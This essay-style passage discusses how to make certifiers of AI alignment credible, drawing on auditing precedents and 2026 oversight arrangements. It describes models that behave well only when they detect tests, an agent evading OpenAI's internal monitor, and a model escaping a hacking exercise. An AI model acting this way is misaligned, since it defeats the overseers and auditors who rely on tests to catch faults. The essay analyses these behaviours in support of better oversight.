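Much of this research asks people to judge how institutions would check AI systems, a job they have never seen done. No known poll measures how many people have heard of an AI tester such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, but the number is probably small. In the 47-country survey, 83% of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country.

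On average, 43% of respondents agreed that current rules and safeguards for AI were adequate, though few knew of any. At least a quarter of all respondents must therefore have approved of the rules without knowing of one. In the Czech Republic, 36% thought the rules were adequate but only 5% knew of any, even though the EU had already adopted its AI Act.

One of the survey's main conclusions concerns what best predicts trust in AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that the strongest predictor was a combination of believing the rules are adequate and having confidence in institutions to develop and use AI. They took this to suggest that better safeguards would raise trust. But if many people approve of rules they know nothing about, part of the link may be that some people assume those in charge are doing a good job. The measure also combines confidence in governments, universities and technology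 companies, so it can't show which of them matters.

The same survey asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party came last of eight options, with 74%, while the other seven got between 82% and 86%. Being able to keep their data out of the system came first, and people may care more about that than about outside checks. Or they may have wondered who the third party was. The Swiss interviewees wanted to know who awards a label and how the auditors reach their decision before they would be convinced by it.

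When people know nothing about a certifier, they probably judge it by whatever it reminds them of. This is also trust transfer, but from a familiar institution to an unfamiliar one rather than from a company to its product. Singaporeans may trust their government to regulate AI because they trust it in general. After a pilot study that gave the accounting firm KPMG as an example of a commercial certifier, Blösser and Weihrauch removed all such examples from the main experiment in case participants were reacting to the names.

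Pollsters could measure how much respondents are guessing by adding an invented body, such as a "National AI Testing Board", to a list of real ones. If respondents trusted it as much as a real tester, their answers would mostly reflect their opinion of bodies that sound national and official.

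## What would make a certifier of alignment credible?

A credible certifier would need the skill and access to find faults, and someone other than the developer would have to choose it, pay it and act on its findings. Even that certifier could honestly certify today only that a company followed a procedure or that a system passed particular tests, not that the system is aligned.

Opinion polls cannot settle who deserves this job, since a preference for government certificates is not evidence that governments are good at testing AI.

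### Three things a certificate could mean

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot carries a certificate. The certifier might be vouching for any of three things.

| Claim | What the certifier has to examine | How the chatbot could still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| The developer followed a procedure | Records of training, testing and monitoring | The procedure was a poor one |
| The chatbot passed stated tests | Its results on those tests | The tests missed something, or the developer has since changed the model |
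| The chatbot is aligned | What it would do in any situation, including when nobody is checking | It could still make honest mistakes |

Auditors in fields such as accounting and data security have decades of experience checking whether companies follow procedures. But a developer could pass that kind of audit by keeping perfect records of a useless test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake an audit with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. She runs a firm that sells such audits, so she has an interest in higher standards for them, but her warning is fair because few customers will look beyond the logo to check what the audit covered.

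A certificate of alignment would also have to state whose goals the system is meant to pursue, the pharmacy's or its customers'.

### Why passing tests does not establish alignment

Testers see only a sample of what a system does, and some situations are too dangerous to create, such as one in which a model has a real chance to escape its developer's control. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

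A hypothetical model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks but never when it detects a test. The table shows how it would do in 1,000 tests.

| Share of tests it recognises | Expected failures | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 90% | 1 | 37% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

Running more tests would help in the middle two rows, but not in the last. If the model can detect every test, it could pass a million of them and still misbehave to any extent elsewhere.

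A product that behaves differently when tested can mislead a certifier. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that could detect an official emissions test and turn up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions during normal driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but training could lead an AI model to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the group's joint work with OpenAI, which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

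The AI equivalent of measuring emissions on the road is to examine what models do during training and everyday work. Outside testers have usually received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A misaligned model could do damage while the company is still using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. Apollo points out that pre-release tests could not have caught an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it offers the deeper evaluations it recommends, but its example is a good one.

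Researchers may eventually be able to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, which would make it much harder for a model to pass certification by behaving well only during tests. For now, studying those workings can add evidence but cannot prove that a model is aligned.

Aviation regulators approve aircraft that might crash, and passengers sensibly board them, so a certifier of alignment may not need to offer proof to be credible. But engineers understand fairly well how a wing fails, and a wing doesn't behave differently when an inspector is watching, as an AI model might. Regulators can also learn from decades of flights, while each new AI model may differ from the last in ways that matter.

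Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort audits of leading AI developers into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the model could still have deceived the company itself.

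They also recommend that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, which can happen within weeks. An honest certificate for the pharmacy's chatbot might therefore state that version 4.1 gave no dangerous answers to 1,000 questions about medicines in March. It might also identify who wrote the questions, list what the auditors could not see, and state that it expires at the next update.

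### Six conditions, and what goes wrong without them

Even this modest certificate is worth little unless people have reason to believe the certifier. Six conditions matter most:

- Competence: without it, the certifier overlooks faults or accepts bad tests.
- Access: without it, the company can keep the worst evidence out of sight.
- Independent payment and appointment: without them, the certifier has a reason to please the company.
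- Freedom to publish: without it, the company can bury a bad result.
- Consequences for failure: without them, a company can fail an audit and carry on as before.
- Liability for a false certificate: without it, a certifier can sell approval without doing the work.

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. An independent certifier that doesn't understand AI will make honest mistakes, and an expert that sees only the evidence the company selects may be no more reliable.

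### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on payment comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's regulator at 473 plants.

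About half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as dust and soot, when 59% actually did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants assigned to it also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so they already knew how to measure pollution.

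The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect was due to random assignment, central payment or the repeated measurements. It also relied on engineers being able to go back to a chimney and measure again, but nobody has an instrument that measures alignment. Paying auditors differently can make them more honest about what they know, but it cannot give them a way to measure alignment. The lesson therefore applies best to certificates for procedures and tests, which a second auditor can check.

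Credit rating agencies failed in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated the securities. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Only six American private-sector companies had that rating in early 2010. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were later downgraded.

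Payment was only part of the problem, because the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. A change in the 1970s gives cleaner evidence of the effect of payment. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. S&P's ratings were lower on average until it also started charging issuers, and then they rose to about the level of Moody's.

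The pressure could be worse in AI, where very few companies build the most capable models. An auditor that loses one of six possible clients has lost a large part of its market.

### Easy certificates and empty threats

A lax certificate can be worse than none. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman (unconnected with the survey firm Edelman) studied privacy seals, the badges that websites displayed to reassure visitors. About 5.4% of sites with the best-known seal, from a company called TRUSTe, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other popular sites.

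His explanation is adverse selection. A site with a good reputation gains little from a badge, while a dubious one gains a lot, so dubious sites have more reason to apply. If the certifier hardly checks them, they get the badge. A competing seal with somewhat stricter rules did slightly better than no seal.

These figures have limits. Edelman measured trustworthiness using a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads, which are related to privacy but not the same. Nearly 95% of the sealed sites passed those tests. Adverse selection also works differently among a handful of AI developers than among thousands of websites. If all the leading developers hire an auditor, the public can't use that fact to tell which of them are careful, and the value of an audit depends on how strict the auditor is.

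Competition between auditors can make them less strict. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues that careful auditors need rules to stop careless ones from undercutting them. A developer could choose a cheap two-week review over a six-month investigation and still truthfully announce that it had an external audit.

Penalties for bad certifiers have often been late or small. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission found that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised, and the company paid $200,000 to settle the case. S&P and Moody's paid far more over their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, about $1.4 billion in 2015 and $864 million in 2017, but only years after investors had lost their money.

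Liability is also harder to get right for AI. A small non-profit couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and the threat of financial ruin might drive away the few groups that can audit AI systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. Auditors would still be liable for inventing a test result, but not for honestly missing a well-hidden fault.

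### What outsiders may see and publish

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

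This is much more than a finished model and a deadline, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that it falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

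The restriction on conversations is serious because employees are often the only people who know what a company has left out. An assessor who reads the files she asked for may never learn which other files exist. A worried engineer could tell her, but he is less likely to if his employer has to be told.

The rules on publication are better, because readers would at least know where information was missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

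*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But if assessors find that a model deceives its users, a long delay would mostly protect sales, so it matters how long the delay lasts and who has the right to end it.

### The arrangements of December 2026

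Nobody yet offers a certificate of alignment that meets all six conditions. The table compares the four main arrangements for checking the most capable systems.

| Condition | Auditors under the White House accord | METR | UK AI Security Institute | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | No required qualifications | Specialist, but small | Specialist government team | Own staff, and can appoint outside experts |
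| Access | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Depends largely on the company | Can demand documents and access to models |
| Independent payment and appointment | No rules against the company choosing and paying | Says it takes no payment for evaluations, but needs an invitation | Public money, but needs cooperation | Public money, and chooses whom to investigate |
| Freedom to publish | No rule | Yes, with redactions | Partial | Partial, since it must protect trade secrets |
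| Consequences for failure | The company's board oversees repairs | Bad publicity | Bad publicity, advice to government | Fines, and limits on sales in the EU |
| Liability for a false certificate | No special rule | Issues no certificate | Issues no certificate | Issues no certificate of alignment |

The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding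 and said AI firms should police themselves.

In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st. The White House's announcement, reported in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, also gave them until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against, and those standards will be the company's own. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

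The accord could still do some good. An auditor who reports to independent directors may give them facts that managers would rather withhold, and directors who ignore a written warning may later have to explain themselves in court. Private firms can also hire staff faster than governments. But Desai notes that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could meet its commitment by hiring the firm that designed its controls, which is close to the system that failed in Gujarat.

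OpenAI presents its four embedded assessors as part of how it meets the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If so, the accord could cover anything from METR searching a training run for hidden misbehaviour to an accountant completing a checklist.

### Independent evaluators

METR and similar groups have the strongest claim to expertise, and they have used it to find real faults. In October 2026, METR reported that it had found several ways for an AI agent to evade the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR accepted the company's conclusion but criticised the argument for it, which an auditor trying to please the company would be unlikely to do.

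METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one incentive to be lenient, but companies don't have to admit evaluators, so one that writes a harsh report might not be invited back. The pool of experts is also small, so evaluators and developers know each other and often consider the same jobs. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire declined. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, but these don't increase the number of experts.

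Some critics distrust evaluators because of their beliefs rather than their finances. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long promoted work on AI risk. Such ties might make an evaluator too ready to see danger. That would matter less for a finding that anyone could check, such as a gap in a monitoring system, than for a judgement such as "the risk is low". Using evaluators with different outlooks would help, if enough competent ones existed.

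Even good evaluators may struggle to keep up. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. By the time Apollo's four months are over, OpenAI may be using a different model.

### Governments as certifiers

A government tester does not need to sell audits, and it can work with secrets that private groups should not have, such as how to build a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that it can find serious problems, as when Claude Mythos 5 broke out of its hacking exercise. But the institute is not a regulator and cannot stop a release, and its access has depended mainly on agreements with companies.

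The institute's parent, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also wants something from the companies the institute tests. In 2025 the department signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to promote the use of AI in public services and, in OpenAI's case, to explore investment in data centres. These agreements do not show that anyone has softened a finding, but an official who discovers an embarrassing fault might have colleagues who are trying to win the cooperation of the company responsible.

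American testers face more direct political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that sees AI as a race with China may not want its experts to say that the leading American model is unsafe.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to source code. It can also order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the EU market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

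The Commission can investigate without a developer's permission, and the developer cannot ignore its findings. But it enforces particular legal duties, so finding no breach would not mean that a model is aligned. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may be unable to examine some of the most worrying behaviour. It has to compete for experts with companies that pay far more, and it must keep trade secrets, so the public may see little of its evidence.

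National interest affects Europe as well. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so a large fine could look like protectionism even if the company deserved it. The Commission might also hesitate to withdraw a model that European firms depend on.

### Combining the pieces

Different bodies meet different conditions, so a better arrangement could divide the work among them. Developers of the most capable models would pay a compulsory levy to a public body, which would keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them at random as in Gujarat, and send a second team to repeat part of each audit. The law would guarantee auditors access, and a regulator would decide what happens when a developer fails an audit.

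Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They model it on the board that the United States created in 2002, after accounting scandals such as Enron's, to inspect the auditors of public companies. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The paper's contributors include staff at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work from these reforms but would also have to follow the stricter rules.

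Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body to test advanced models before release. The discussions followed a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it oversees. The authority has some power over those firms because brokers generally have to join and a government agency supervises it. An AI version would lack that power if companies could leave whenever they disliked a result.

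Scarce expertise is the most practical obstacle to assigning auditors at random. If only four groups can investigate deception in a large model, and one of them has just worked for the developer, only three remain to choose from. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies give their findings little weight. A levy could pay for training more evaluators, but they would take years to gain experience.

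Secrecy also makes it harder to rotate auditors, because each new team that sees a developer's training methods could leak them to a rival or a foreign government. Auditors could work on the developer's premises and leave with only their conclusions, as some financial and security auditors do with sensitive material. The public would then have to trust the auditors' summary, which is a reason to have a second team check it.

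National interests are harder to keep out of certification. A Chinese developer is unlikely to open its records to auditors appointed by the US government, and an American developer is also unlikely to open its records to auditors appointed by the Chinese government. The two countries could agree on common tests and each check its own companies, but each would then depend on the other's certifier, and that certifier's government might want its own companies to pass.
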